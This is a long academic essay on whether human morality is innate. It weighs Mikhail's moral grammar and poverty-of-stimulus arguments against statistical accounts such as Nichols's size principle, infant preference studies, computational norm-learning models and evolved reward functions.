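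Victor never touches the man, so Mikhail counts two batteries for him and three for Ian, and this difference is supposed to help explain why more people excuse Victor. Phelan doubts that anyone thinks of Ian's touching the man as a separate battery that Ian knows he is committing. Also, a ban on intentional battery forbids two batteries as firmly as three, so to explain the percentages by the count, Mikhail needs an additional assumption about how the number of offences affects people's willingness to condemn.

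Mikhail's definition of *knowingly* causing something is similarly incomplete. It requires roughly that one act come before another and result in it. Phelan imagines Sam, a child who hits a ball for the first time and breaks a neighbour's window. Sam satisfies the definition, although he had no idea he could hit a ball that far. Mikhail avoids such cases by stipulating that everyone in his trolley stories knows what their acts will cause. But working out what people know is part of the conversion he set out to explain, and a learner would need a fair understanding of other minds before it could use his rules.

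Demont objects more generally to the method because the psychologists who decide which judgements reveal the moral grammar are also building the theory of it. Unless they choose their evidence independently of the theory, its predictions could be trivially true.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Suppose that Mikhail has described the adult's moral rules correctly. Children might still have learned them. For language, Chomsky's followers rule this out with an *argument from the poverty of the stimulus*, which holds that children know more than their experience could have taught them. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, gives its general form, which comes to this:

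1. By a certain age, children follow a particular rule.
2. The evidence that they have met by then also fits many other rules.
3. No general-purpose way of learning would lead them from that evidence to this rule instead of the others.

Therefore, some innate capacity specific to the subject limits the rules that children consider.

Premise 2 holds for any learner that has not seen every possible case, and by itself it shows only that children have some bias. A nativist needs premise 3 to show that the bias is specifically *moral*. Statistical accounts of how children might learn the trolley rules, which Mikhail has criticised, deny premise 3.

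Phelan points out that Mikhail's book does not assess the argument as it applies to morality, but Dwyer defends a version of it. As Prinz reports it, her argument concerns the distinction between moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, and conventions, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to the office. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to show sensitivity to this distinction. Parents punish violations of both kinds of rule and do not explain the difference. Parenting varies a great deal around the world, yet children everywhere seem to draw the same distinction. Dwyer concludes that they have an innate capacity to do so.

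Prinz replies that the evidence children receive is much richer than this suggests. In the studies he cites, parents tend to assert their power and appeal to people's rights when a child commits a moral offence, but reason with the child and appeal to social order when the child breaks a convention. Researchers have found similar differences in Japan and India. Other children also react differently to the two kinds of offence. A boy who comes to school in pyjamas gets teased, while one who starts fights makes enemies. A child could learn the distinction between morality and convention by copying these reactions.

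Prinz's evidence has a small gap. The studies of parents cover three-year-olds, who are slightly older than the children in Dwyer's argument, so he has to assume that parents behave the same way with younger children. To support this, he describes a party with four children about eighteen months old, whose parents reacted angrily when one child hurt another but not when a child broke a rule of etiquette. One party with four toddlers is weak evidence, but Dwyer's claim that parents give no useful guidance still looks less secure than it did.

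The comparison with grammar is also weakest here. Adults tell children not to hit, make them apologise, and send them to sit in the corner, but they don't punish children for grammatical mistakes. Moral education includes explicit rules and plenty of correction, so an argument that starts from the scarcity of instruction needs more support in ethics than in linguistics.

A nativist can respond that instruction covers only a few kinds of misconduct. A small girl may learn from experience that bullying is wrong, but she has no such experience of embezzlement or axe murder. Prinz answers that adults also tell her not to harm people, and that she can apply this general rule to new cases. He predicts that children will do worse where no such rule exists, for instance when guessing what adults think about sex or rank. He challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children make reliably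 without enough instruction.

"Don't harm people" is less informative than Prinz needs it to be. It condemns the nurse and fails to separate Hank from Ian, since both men cause a death. The distinction between means and side effects would suit the argument better than the one Dwyer chose, because adults who draw it usually cannot state it and so can hardly teach it in words. They may still teach it in other ways. For example, a parent who gets much angrier about a deliberate shove than an accidental one is teaching a lesson about intentions. Premise 1 would also need evidence that young children draw the distinction, but Mikhail's grammar describes the mature moral sense.

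The obvious test of whether morality is innate would be to raise a child without moral guidance, but that would be unethical. A famous substitute is the case of Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, apparently having grown up alone. Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, a young physician, took him in and named him. One day, after Victor had done his lessons well, Itard threw the boy's books around the room and dragged him towards a closet where the boy had once been confined. Victor had always accepted punishment that he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted, and considered it proof that the boy had a sense of justice.

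Prinz doubts that Victor's reaction showed an innate sense of justice. By then Itard had spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so he may have taught Victor the sense of justice he thought he had found. Or Victor may have been upset at being attacked instead of praised as usual. Even rats can react violently when punishment suddenly replaces a reward they expected.

### What infants prefer

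Infants have had less instruction than Victor, so a moral preference in the first year of life would be harder to attribute to teaching. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. One figure helped it up and another pushed it back down. When the infants could choose between the two figures, they preferred the helper. Many researchers then tried to repeat the result, but their findings conflicted.

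Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, used a standard procedure, registered their plans in advance and ran the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents as part of the ManyBabies collaboration. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some infants saw the original scene. Others saw the figures push an inanimate object up or down the hill, which tested whether infants just like things that push upwards.

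In the social version, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper, and in the version with the object, 55.85 per cent chose the figure that pushed it up. Neither result differed from chance or from the other. If about half of the 567 infants were in each group, the margin of error on the first percentage is roughly six percentage points, so a preference of 60 per cent or more would very probably have shown up. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) revises only the analysis of whether infants chose differently once they had grown used to the scene. There was no detectable effect, though the statistical support for its absence was weak, and the study's conclusions stand.

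This removes most of the support that the hill experiment gave to the nativists. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is absent, weaker than earlier work suggested, or slower to develop. However, they tested only this scene and excluded 44 per cent of the infants who took part from their analysis. Brain recordings suggest that infants process hindering differently from helping when the character is struggling to open a box, but the recordings gave no sign that infants wanted to approach one figure or avoid the other.

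The result is less damaging to Mikhail, because his theory does not predict that infants will prefer helpers. A moral grammar assigns verdicts to acts, and an infant could like helpers without thinking that anyone had done wrong. A principle might also be innate but appear only later, as adult teeth do. The experiment could therefore neither confirm nor refute the moral grammar. But because the infants did not reach for the helper, nativists have lost what had looked like their best evidence that children make moral evaluations before being taught to.

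### Rules found everywhere

Universal moral rules would be another sign of a common inheritance. Prinz argues that the rules must be universal, that there must be no good way to explain them without innate rules, and that the innate machinery behind them must be specific to morality. Universality alone is not enough, since the use of fire and clothing is more or less universal and nobody thinks it is innate.

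A ban on harm is the natural candidate for an innate moral rule. Prinz's counterexamples include the Ilongot of the Philippines, among whom a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. The women cheered when he came home. Nativists can retreat to a schematic rule, "don't harm *x*, unless *P*", and let each culture decide who *x* is and what *P* allows. Prinz considers this empty, because if a culture can write in any exception, the rule would still be true with any other verb in place of "harm".

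Mikhail's grammar is more specific than that, since the principle of double effect restricts which harms can be exceptions. But this makes Ilongot headhunting harder for him to explain. Taking a stranger's head to become a man is battery as a means to an end, without consent, and it saves nobody. The rules would have to let local custom override the ban on intentional battery, and Mikhail would then need to say how far custom can go.

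Incest looks more promising, because inbreeding is harmful and evolution could have given us an aversion to it. Prinz accepts that it may have, but an aversion is not a moral rule. People avoid rotten food without condemning those who eat it. To turn avoidance into a taboo, a community has to punish offenders and teach them to feel ashamed. In one large sample of cultures, only 44 per cent had a taboo against incest within the immediate family, far fewer than one would expect if the rule itself were innate.

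Prinz's own explanation starts from emotions that evolved for other purposes. We feel disgust because of rotting meat and disease, and we care about our friends because we are sociable. He thinks parents everywhere have discovered that they can shape a child's behaviour by attaching bad feelings to it, and that moral rules are the result. He compares morality to the ball games in a flea circus, where the trainer coats a ball in a chemical that fleas dislike, so each flea that touches it kicks it towards another. The fleas appear to be playing catch even though they have no instinct for it.

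Prinz counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. This is stricter than Carruthers's standard, which requires only that the trait be unlearned. By Carruthers's standard, the disgust and sympathy in Prinz's account are innate, so Prinz's alternative has plenty of built-in content, though no built-in principles.

### Languages that nobody speaks

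Chomsky's argument now faces challenges within linguistics because language models write fluent English without a built-in universal grammar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) responds to 25 commentaries on what linguists should conclude from this.

In English, "The nurse is late" becomes the question "Is the nurse late?" A child who heard only simple sentences could conclude that speakers move the first "is" to the front, or that they move the "is" of the main clause. Only the second rule forms the right question from "The nurse who is late is kind", and linguists have long offered children's preference for it as evidence of innate grammar. In 2018, researchers found that a type of neural network trained to turn statements into questions learned the first rule, which is based on word order. In 2025, another team trained models on the same data with a different,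 more realistic objective, and the models learned the second rule, which is based on sentence structure.

This is direct evidence against premise 3 for one rule of language, since a learner with no built-in grammar learned the correct generalisation from ambiguous examples. But the learner still had a bias, because changing its objective changed the rule it learned from the same sentences. The choice of objective therefore supplied part of what nativists had attributed to innate grammar.

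The dispute about *impossible languages* concerns how closely such a bias resembles a child's. These are invented languages with rules that no human language uses, such as putting the word for "not" exactly four words after the verb. If models learned them as easily as English, their success with English would tell us little about children, who on Chomsky's view are limited to languages of the human kind. If models learned them less easily, a general learner would share some of the limits that Chomsky attributed to universal grammar. Futrell and Mahowald took part in experiments on this in 2024, using languages whose rules depend on word order alone, but they still describe which languages models can and cannot learn as a question for further research. They list the models' ability to learn patterns unlikely to occur in any human language among the present shortcomings that critics cite.

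Large models are also trained on far more language than any child hears, so a model that succeeds has not necessarily learned from poor evidence. Partly for this reason, Futrell and Mahowald want more work with smaller and more varied training sets. So far, this work has shown that a model can learn the rule without having it built in, but not that a child could learn it from what a child hears.

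The moral version of the experiment is hard to specify because it would need impossible moralities, codes that no human community could adopt or pass on to its children. Prinz's examples leave few obvious candidates. Even a code that permits an act on Friday morning and forbids it on Saturday would not qualify, since observant Jews have kept the Sabbath for well over two thousand years.

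## How general principles could themselves be learned

The case for a moral grammar depends on the premise that no general-purpose learning method could get children from the evidence they have to the moral rules they acquire. The philosopher Shaun Nichols rejects this premise in *Rational rules* (2021), arguing that children could acquire several supposedly innate features of morality by the kind of statistical inference they use to learn other things.

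On his account, adults tell children many rules outright but rarely say exactly what a rule covers. A girl who hears that she must keep promises could take this to forbid only breaking her own. She could also take it to mean that she must reduce promise-breaking in general, for example by stopping her brother from breaking his promises. An *act-based* rule forbids causing an outcome but permits allowing it, while a *consequence-based* rule forbids both. People tend to assume, without being told, that a rule is act-based. Nativists explain this kind of fact by an innate grammar.

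### The size principle

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains Nichols's main idea with dice. A friend owns dice with anything from six to ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided die would have had to land on its five lowest numbers every time. If she has one die of each size, there is an 83 per cent chance that she rolled the six-sided die and about a 0.2 per cent chance that she rolled the ten-sided one.

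The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose that a rule covers $h$ cases and that a teacher draws $n$ examples at random from those cases. The probability of getting those particular examples is

$$P(\text{examples}\mid\text{rule}) = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{n}$$

When several rules fit the examples, the *size principle* favours the one that covers the fewest cases, and favours it more strongly with each additional example.

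Suppose the wide reading of the promise rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, and the girl starts 90 per cent confident of the wide reading. She then hears four reprimands, all for promises that the culprit broke personally. Each is twice as probable on the narrow reading, so the odds in its favour rise from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent. After seven such reprimands, the probability would be 93 per cent. Her confidence shifts because she notices that no one complains when a person allows a promise to be broken, although nobody has told her that this is all right.

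In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) took the principle from research on word learning. Someone who hears three Dalmatians called "feps" will guess that the word means Dalmatians, because if it meant dogs in general, the examples would probably have included other breeds. They argued that children could reason the same way from limited, ambiguous evidence to interpret moral rules narrowly.

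Nichols applies the principle to other distinctions too. Harms that people bring about intentionally are a subset of the harms they foresee. In May's example, one pupil makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another sets off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. A child who hears adults condemn only the first kind of behaviour has reason to think the rule covers only that kind. Adults could therefore teach the distinction behind the trolley verdicts through their choice of examples alone. Rules that protect only some people, such as a ban on stealing from one's own community, have the same nested structure. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) that adults can infer how widely a norm applies from a handful of violations, and that children do so in the same way by age seven.

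The size principle would also break the tie over the nurse's injection. Of the eight kinds of act, the consent rule condemns three, the counting and patchwork rules four each, and the harm rule five. Suppose the child begins with the four rules equally likely and hears ten rebukes, which adults pick at random from the kinds of act their rule condemns. In all ten cases, the people affected had not agreed to the act. Her confidence that the injection is allowed should then rise from 50 to about 94 per cent, without any moral principle in the calculation.

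But the consent rule wins because it forbids exactly what she has heard adults condemn. The size principle always favours such a rule. If a child had heard rebukes for hitting, biting and kicking, and relied on the principle alone, she would conclude that the rule covers those three acts but not axe murder. She needs a prior that makes "don't hurt people" more likely than such a list before she has any evidence.

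She also needs to be right about how adults choose their examples. If adults comment on whatever acts come up, a reprimand for a broken promise is equally probable on both readings of the rule, because both forbid it. The probability of the narrow reading then stays at 10 per cent however many reprimands she hears. Real parents probably fall in between, since they notice what a child does more readily than what she lets happen. If parents who held the wide rule still gave four reprimands in five for things people did themselves, four examples would raise the probability of the narrow reading only to 21 per cent. The assumption about sampling is therefore an inductive bias too. A child might learn it in another subject, where she can check how her teachers pick examples, but she cannot learn it from the examples of moral rules.

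May reports that in recorded conversations with children, adults mostly talk about what the child herself should or shouldn't do, which supports Nichols's picture of the evidence. May also points out that much ordinary wrongdoing consists of omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accept this, because one clear reprimand for an omission rules out any reading on which the rule covers only actions, but his account then requires that children receive such reprimands.

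### What people expect of a new rule

In the 2016 experiments, participants inferred that a rule was act-based from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle alone is too weak to explain this. If the wide reading covers twice as many cases, one example raises an undecided learner's confidence in the act-based reading only from 50 to 67 per cent. The participants seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw the example.

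Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this expectation comes from an *overhypothesis* rather than an innate bias, though an innate bias would also explain it. An overhypothesis here is a learned belief about what kind of rules to expect, which then acts as a prior for new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955. Someone might open several bags of marbles and find a single colour in each. If she then draws a blue marble from a new bag, she will expect the rest to be blue, because she has learned that marbles in the same bag share a colour.

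For rules, suppose that a learner begins by treating every possible share of act-based rules, from none to all, as equally likely. If $k$ of the first $n$ rules turn out to be act-based, the probability that the next one is act-based is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Nine out of ten therefore gives 10/12, or 83 per cent. If the size principle is applied from that starting point, a single example raises the probability of the narrow reading to 91 per cent, which is much closer to how participants behaved.

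Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience can shift the expectation. In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then saw a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the last study, participants read examples of either laws that punish only intentional acts or strict-liability laws, which also punish accidents. Those who had read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

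These results show that the bias responds to evidence, but an innate default of the kind Carruthers describes could respond to evidence too. A person might be born expecting act-based rules and still change her mind after three counterexamples. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test children before they had learned many rules, or adults from a society whose rules are mostly consequence-based.

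Adults have also met too many rules for a few more to change their expectations much. An adult who had met 100 rules, 90 of them act-based, would give a new rule an 11 per cent chance of being consequence-based. Three more consequence-based rules should raise that only to 13 per cent, too small a change for an ordinary experiment to detect. Participants may instead have treated the experimenters' rules as a separate group with its own pattern. That would be sensible, since the rules of chess are no guide to the rules of a hospital, but the learner must then also decide which rules belong together.

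### Acts that no rule mentions

No matter how many rules a child hears, they will not cover most of what she could do. She can fill the gap with a *closure principle*, which determines whether the actions they leave out are allowed. The principle of natural liberty allows whatever the rules do not forbid, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids whatever they do not allow. Mikhail includes natural liberty in the innate moral grammar.

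A learner could infer which principle applies from how people teach her. Suppose a house has ten rooms and a child may play in eight of them. A parent who treats rooms as allowed by default only has to name the two forbidden ones, while a parent who treats them as forbidden by default has to name all eight allowed ones. If the child assumes that her parent knows the rules and wants to convey them briefly, hearing two prohibitions suggests that the other rooms are allowed. Psychologists call this assumption that a teacher is well informed and helpful *pedagogical sampling*.

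Nichols and Gaus (2018) found in *Unspoken Rules* that people reason this way. Participants who learned prohibitions inferred that anything not forbidden was allowed, and those who learned permissions inferred that anything not explicitly allowed was forbidden. Participants who learned one of each still leaned towards inferring that a new act was allowed, which the account of teaching does not obviously predict. They were less inclined to infer this when the act was potentially harmful. That finding helps with the axe murder example, because people do not seem to assume that a harmful act is allowed when no rule mentions it. It also means that they bring some view about harm to the task, and the experiment cannot show where they got it.

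Mikhail and Nichols later worked together on a version for adults and children. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told participants about a farm where the mice must follow "The Rules of Mice". The only two rules were one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. The researchers then asked about the green barn. The adults, 40 for each set of rules, answered on scales from 1 to 6, and the 103 children, aged four to six, answered yes or no.

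| The two rules | Adults: green barn permissible | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children who said it was okay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice may visit red and yellow | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit red and yellow | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit red and yellow | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 |

The adults switched almost completely between liberty and prohibition depending on two short sentences. After reading about obligations, they mostly thought that a mouse who had done its duty was not forbidden to go elsewhere, whereas children tended to think that the green barn was off limits. The children's answers after two permissions were similar in direction to the adults', but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

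Among children who heard prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to infer liberty. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which appears to report the finished study, tested 115 adults and 120 children and found that children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about new acts until the age of five. This is some evidence against the view that natural liberty is an innate default, although a nativist can reply that the default matures late. It is also some evidence against Nichols's account, because a four-year-old who reasoned about her teacher as the adults did should have inferred liberty too. Young children may not yet reason about teachers in this way, or they may start with a strong suspicion that unfamiliar acts are forbidden. The second possibility fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that some three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single pointless act.

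Nichols also offers a statistical explanation of the difference between morality and convention, which Dwyer took to be innate. He thinks children use agreement and disagreement as evidence. He compares them to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then sees films in which July is summer. She can resolve the conflict by supposing that each claim is true in its own hemisphere. Similarly, if people disagree about marrying cousins but agree about stealing, a child has reason to treat the rule about cousins as local and the rule about stealing as universal. This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on what people agree on, so in a society where everyone accepted slavery, it would lead a child to think that slavery was universally permissible.

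### Programs that learn norms

Nichols mostly considers one rule at a time. Researchers can use computer models to test whether the approach works for a whole system of values, and building such a model forces them to list everything the learner has at the start.

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how a child might learn how much different people count. Some societies regard hiring one's brother as corruption and others regard it as a duty, so evolution could hardly have fixed the answer in advance. In their model, the weight that person $i$ gives to the welfare of person $j$ is

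$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^{p}\, f^{p}(i,j)$$

Here $f^{p}(i,j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have relationship $p$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i^{p}$ is how much that relationship matters to $i$, and $\phi_{ij}$ covers anything else that makes $i$ care about $j$, such as affection. The relationships are being the same person, kin, members of the same group, fellow human beings, partners in a personal exchange of favours, and members of a wider cooperating community.

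Suppose a woman gives kinship a weight of 0.3 and humanity in general 0.2. Her brother's welfare then counts at 0.5, the sum of the two weights, and a stranger's at 0.2, so she would rather give her brother three units of welfare (worth 1.5 to her) than give the stranger five (worth 1). An observer who works out her weights from a few such choices can predict how she will treat a nephew the observer has never met.

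The learner also has an overhypothesis, which is that people in a group have weights scattered around a group average. It infers the average and the individuals' weights together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups and showed the learner 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 decisions, nearly all made by its relatives and members of its own group. The learner soon inferred these people's values but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. It identified the cooperating community quickly, but it was slower and made more mistakes when identifying individual pairs who exchanged favours.

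This learner still only knows what others value. To explain how it comes to hold values itself, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two *meta-values*, which are preferences about what to value. The first favors weights that resemble those of the people the learner cares about, and the second favors weights that are consistent with its feelings towards particular individuals.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, had the learner infer explicit rules. Their simulated agents get rewards for eating apples and can clean a nearby river to keep the apples growing. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a requirement that cleaners clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible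 norms. It assumes that the others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests, so when an agent walks past an apple it would have enjoyed, the newcomer suspects that a norm forbids taking it.

The newcomer became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by reward and punishment needed millions. Much of this speed comes from the list of only 68 candidates, because a small hypothesis space makes learning faster. The newcomer's average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the newcomer took the failures as evidence that no such duty existed.

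The program also learned many norms that did not exist. With all five real norms in force, it found 83 per cent of them, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of roughly thirteen. For instance, it accepted a norm against moving when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because no agent had ever done so. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Another cause of false norms was a shortcut in the calculation, which assessed each norm as if it were the only one. A norm that already explained the behaviour therefore did not make overlapping norms less credible.

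Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced the agents as they aged and died. The ban on taking too many apples passed to newcomers even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties were eventually lost even with lifespans of 600. Newcomers could learn the ban by watching any agent, because it applied to everyone, whereas a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to watch. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they abandoned duties halfway through. In another experiment, three agents who began with no norms watched one another, tried out possible rules and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms were useless, or "silly", so a general disposition to find and follow norms was enough to produce a normative system but not to ensure that it was a good one.

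### Mikhail's doubts

Mikhail reviewed *Rational Rules* and remained unconvinced. He objects that Nichols's learner already has complex concepts such as *agent*, *intention*, *cause* and *wrong*, as well as the hypotheses it chooses among and the statistical methods for choosing. Nichols admits that the learner already has the concepts. A child cannot work out whether a rule covers only intended harms or also foreseen ones unless she can tell the two apart.

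Some of these concepts may come from general learning. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points to evidence that infants can discern other people's goals from their behaviour by nine months and relate means to goals by twelve to sixteen months. He argues that they gradually build a model of other people by forming and correcting expectations, much as they learn about physical causes. Even with an innate grammar, he adds, they would still have to identify the things to which its categories apply. The ages alone don't show whether these abilities are learned, since an innate ability could also develop in stages. And a child could become very good at predicting what people do, and even what they punish, without having the idea that some acts are wrong.

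But someone can have the concepts of harm, intention and wrongness and still have no view about whether intended harm is wrong. If Nichols needs innate concepts but no innate principles, his account assumes less innate structure than the moral grammar theory does.

Mikhail also objects that Nichols shows only how children *might* acquire moral rules, not how real children do. Nativists claim that learning the rules is improbable given how children develop, not that it is logically impossible. The objection is fair to raise against the experiments on adults, who already know hundreds of rules. The studies of children help a little, although even a four-year-old has had years of instruction. A better test would follow the same children over time, recording the reprimands they hear and checking whether their interpretations change when the size principle predicts they should. Nativists would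 need the same records to show that the evidence children get is too poor to make learning the rules probable.

Mikhail's remaining doubt is about the complexity of the rules children have to learn. Rules about barns and broken promises are simple, but he thinks every normal child has a grammar that covers murder, assault and fraud, excuses such as duress and provocation, the duty to rescue, negligence and the principle of double effect. To judge negligence, for example, a person has to compare what someone did with what they could have done. Mikhail concludes that Nichols has not shown how anyone could learn such rules by statistical inference from examples.

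This seems the hardest of the three to answer. A learner can use the size principle only to choose between hypotheses she already has, and she is least likely to have the complicated rules. Suppose that a boy has never heard anyone blamed for hitting an attacker. The size principle rightly favours "don't hit people unless they attack you" over "don't hit people", because it is narrower. But if he has also never heard anyone blamed for hitting people on boats, the principle favours an exception for boats just as much. To learn only the first exception, he must find self-defence more natural than boats as an exception before he looks at the evidence. His wider experience might teach him this, since threats matter to people in many ways and being on a boat rarely excuses anything, but Nichols's experiments do not test whether it does.

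It is also unclear how much of Mikhail's list children know. If a ten-year-old has only a rough sense of negligence, and lawyers learn the rest at university, an innate grammar has less to explain. The nearly equal split over Ned's loop of track suggests that even adults have a patchy grasp of double effect.

### Changing one's mind

May accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it leaves out an important way of learning. Children learn mainly from what parents and society treat as violations, and society can be wrong. Nichols replies that different evidence can lead people to more inclusive rules, such as a right to vote that includes women. May asks why anyone starts to supply that different evidence.

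May's example is the rapid change in Americans' attitudes to gay people. Opinion shifted across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so generational replacement explains little of it. It also doesn't look as if an authority told everyone that "love thy neighbour" applied more widely than they had thought. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved a daughter or respected a colleague who then came out as gay. They could not easily go on respecting that person's relationship while condemning all others like it, and many stopped condemning them. May calls this *consistency reasoning*, and it looks quite different from estimating a rule from a sample of violations.

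Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build consistency reasoning into their statistical model through a second meta-value, which they took from earlier work on the topic. If someone with parochial values grows fond of one outsider, the model represents her affection as a high $\phi_{ij}$ that her principles do not explain. She can remove the mismatch by giving more weight to humanity in general, and she will then care more about outsiders she has never met.

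However, a father can also restore consistency by rejecting his daughter, and some fathers do. Whether he does this or gives up the old rule depends on how strong his affection is compared with the rule, and he did not infer that affection from a sample of reprimands. May's example therefore gives feelings a role in moral learning that the size principle does not, without requiring any innate moral principle.

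### What the learner still has to start with

None of these accounts begins with a blank mind.

| Account | What the learner works out | What it has from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nichols | How far a rule reaches, what to expect of new rules, and the status of acts that no rule mentions | Concepts such as intention and wrongness, the candidate readings, and an assumption about how teachers choose examples |
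| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | How much weight people and groups give to each relationship | Six relationships that can matter, the assumption that people choose noisily but sensibly, and two meta-values |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Which norms the others follow | A list of 68 norms, the assumption that everyone shares and knows the norms, a fairly accurate model of the other agents, and a cost for breaking a norm |

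The model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues is closer to a moral grammar than their paper's title suggests. They compare it to the theory that children are born with the principles of grammar and learn only the settings for their own language. Their simulations start with six relationships built in, including kinship, so the learner never has to discover that kinship can be a reason to help someone. They allow that a learner with a rich enough hypothesis space might find the six relationships for itself.

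A learner can learn her priors too, but only by relying on higher-level priors, and the one at the top of any such hierarchy is not learned. A child may get her expectation of act-based rules from the rules she has met, but the calculation that gave 83 per cent began by treating every possible *share* of act-based rules as equally likely. Another prior that sounds just as impartial treats every possible *pattern* as equally likely, so that ten rules have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally probable arrangements. Under that prior, the next rule has a 50 per cent chance of being act-based even if nine of the previous ten were, or ninety of the previous hundred. The child who polled all the surviving rules about the injection was defeated by the same tie. A prior over shares avoids it by assuming that rules resemble one another. The learner could acquire that assumption from experience of other things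 that come in families, but only if she already expected families to be alike in having members that resemble one another.

That prior can be free of moral content, but it is less clear whether the motive to comply can be too. Nichols thinks people are built to follow rules in general, so understanding a rule gives them some motivation to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a similar motive by penalizing every violation, and the agents obeyed silly norms as faithfully as useful ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the universal core of human morality includes an inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare. This inclination is the most plainly moral ingredient in the three accounts, though it is not a rule about how to act, and it would give a learner a reason to object to a norm that hurt people for no benefit.

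## How innate drives give rise to human values

A learner can work out a community's norms without wanting to follow them. In humans, the motive to comply, like any concern for other people's welfare, must come from what evolution built into the brain. Hunger, pain and the comfort of being held are plausible innate drives, but adults also care about promises, justice and the reputation of their home town. Evolution can hardly have supplied a separate drive for each of these, so some process must turn a limited set of innate rewards into many values.

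### Thirst in a simulated world

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually take the reward as given and study how a learner gets more of it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked instead which reward evolution would choose. For a particular learner and a range of environments, they define the optimal reward function as

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

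Here $h$ is the whole history of a learner that spends its life pursuing the reward $r$ in one of those environments, and $F(h)$ is its fitness at the end. The learner responds only to $r$ and has no access to $F$.

In one simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds a point of fitness. Drinking adds none. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that thirst returns. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

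| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The important difference is in the top row, because the agent is nearly always hungry. In that row, thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, but agents penalised too heavily for it drank so often that they ate too little.

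An agent rewarded only for eating should eventually discover that it needs water. But it has only one lifetime to do so, and a mild innate dislike of thirst presumably helps it learn this faster. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as on what is good for it.

None of these rewards is tied to a place, yet the agent comes to value places. It estimates the value of each move by adding the immediate reward to 0.99 times the value of the best move available afterwards. If food gave a reward of 1 and everything else gave 0, a square ten steps from the food would be worth about $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, even though the square itself gives no reward. In the simulation, agents learned to go back and forth between the food and the water. The innate reward captured what all the grids had in common, and agents born into grids with different layouts learned different routes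 from it.

A second simulation produced something like play. Food was hidden in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function made a half-open box less unpleasant than other hungry states, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew how to get it, while agents with a purely fitness-based reward only then began learning how.

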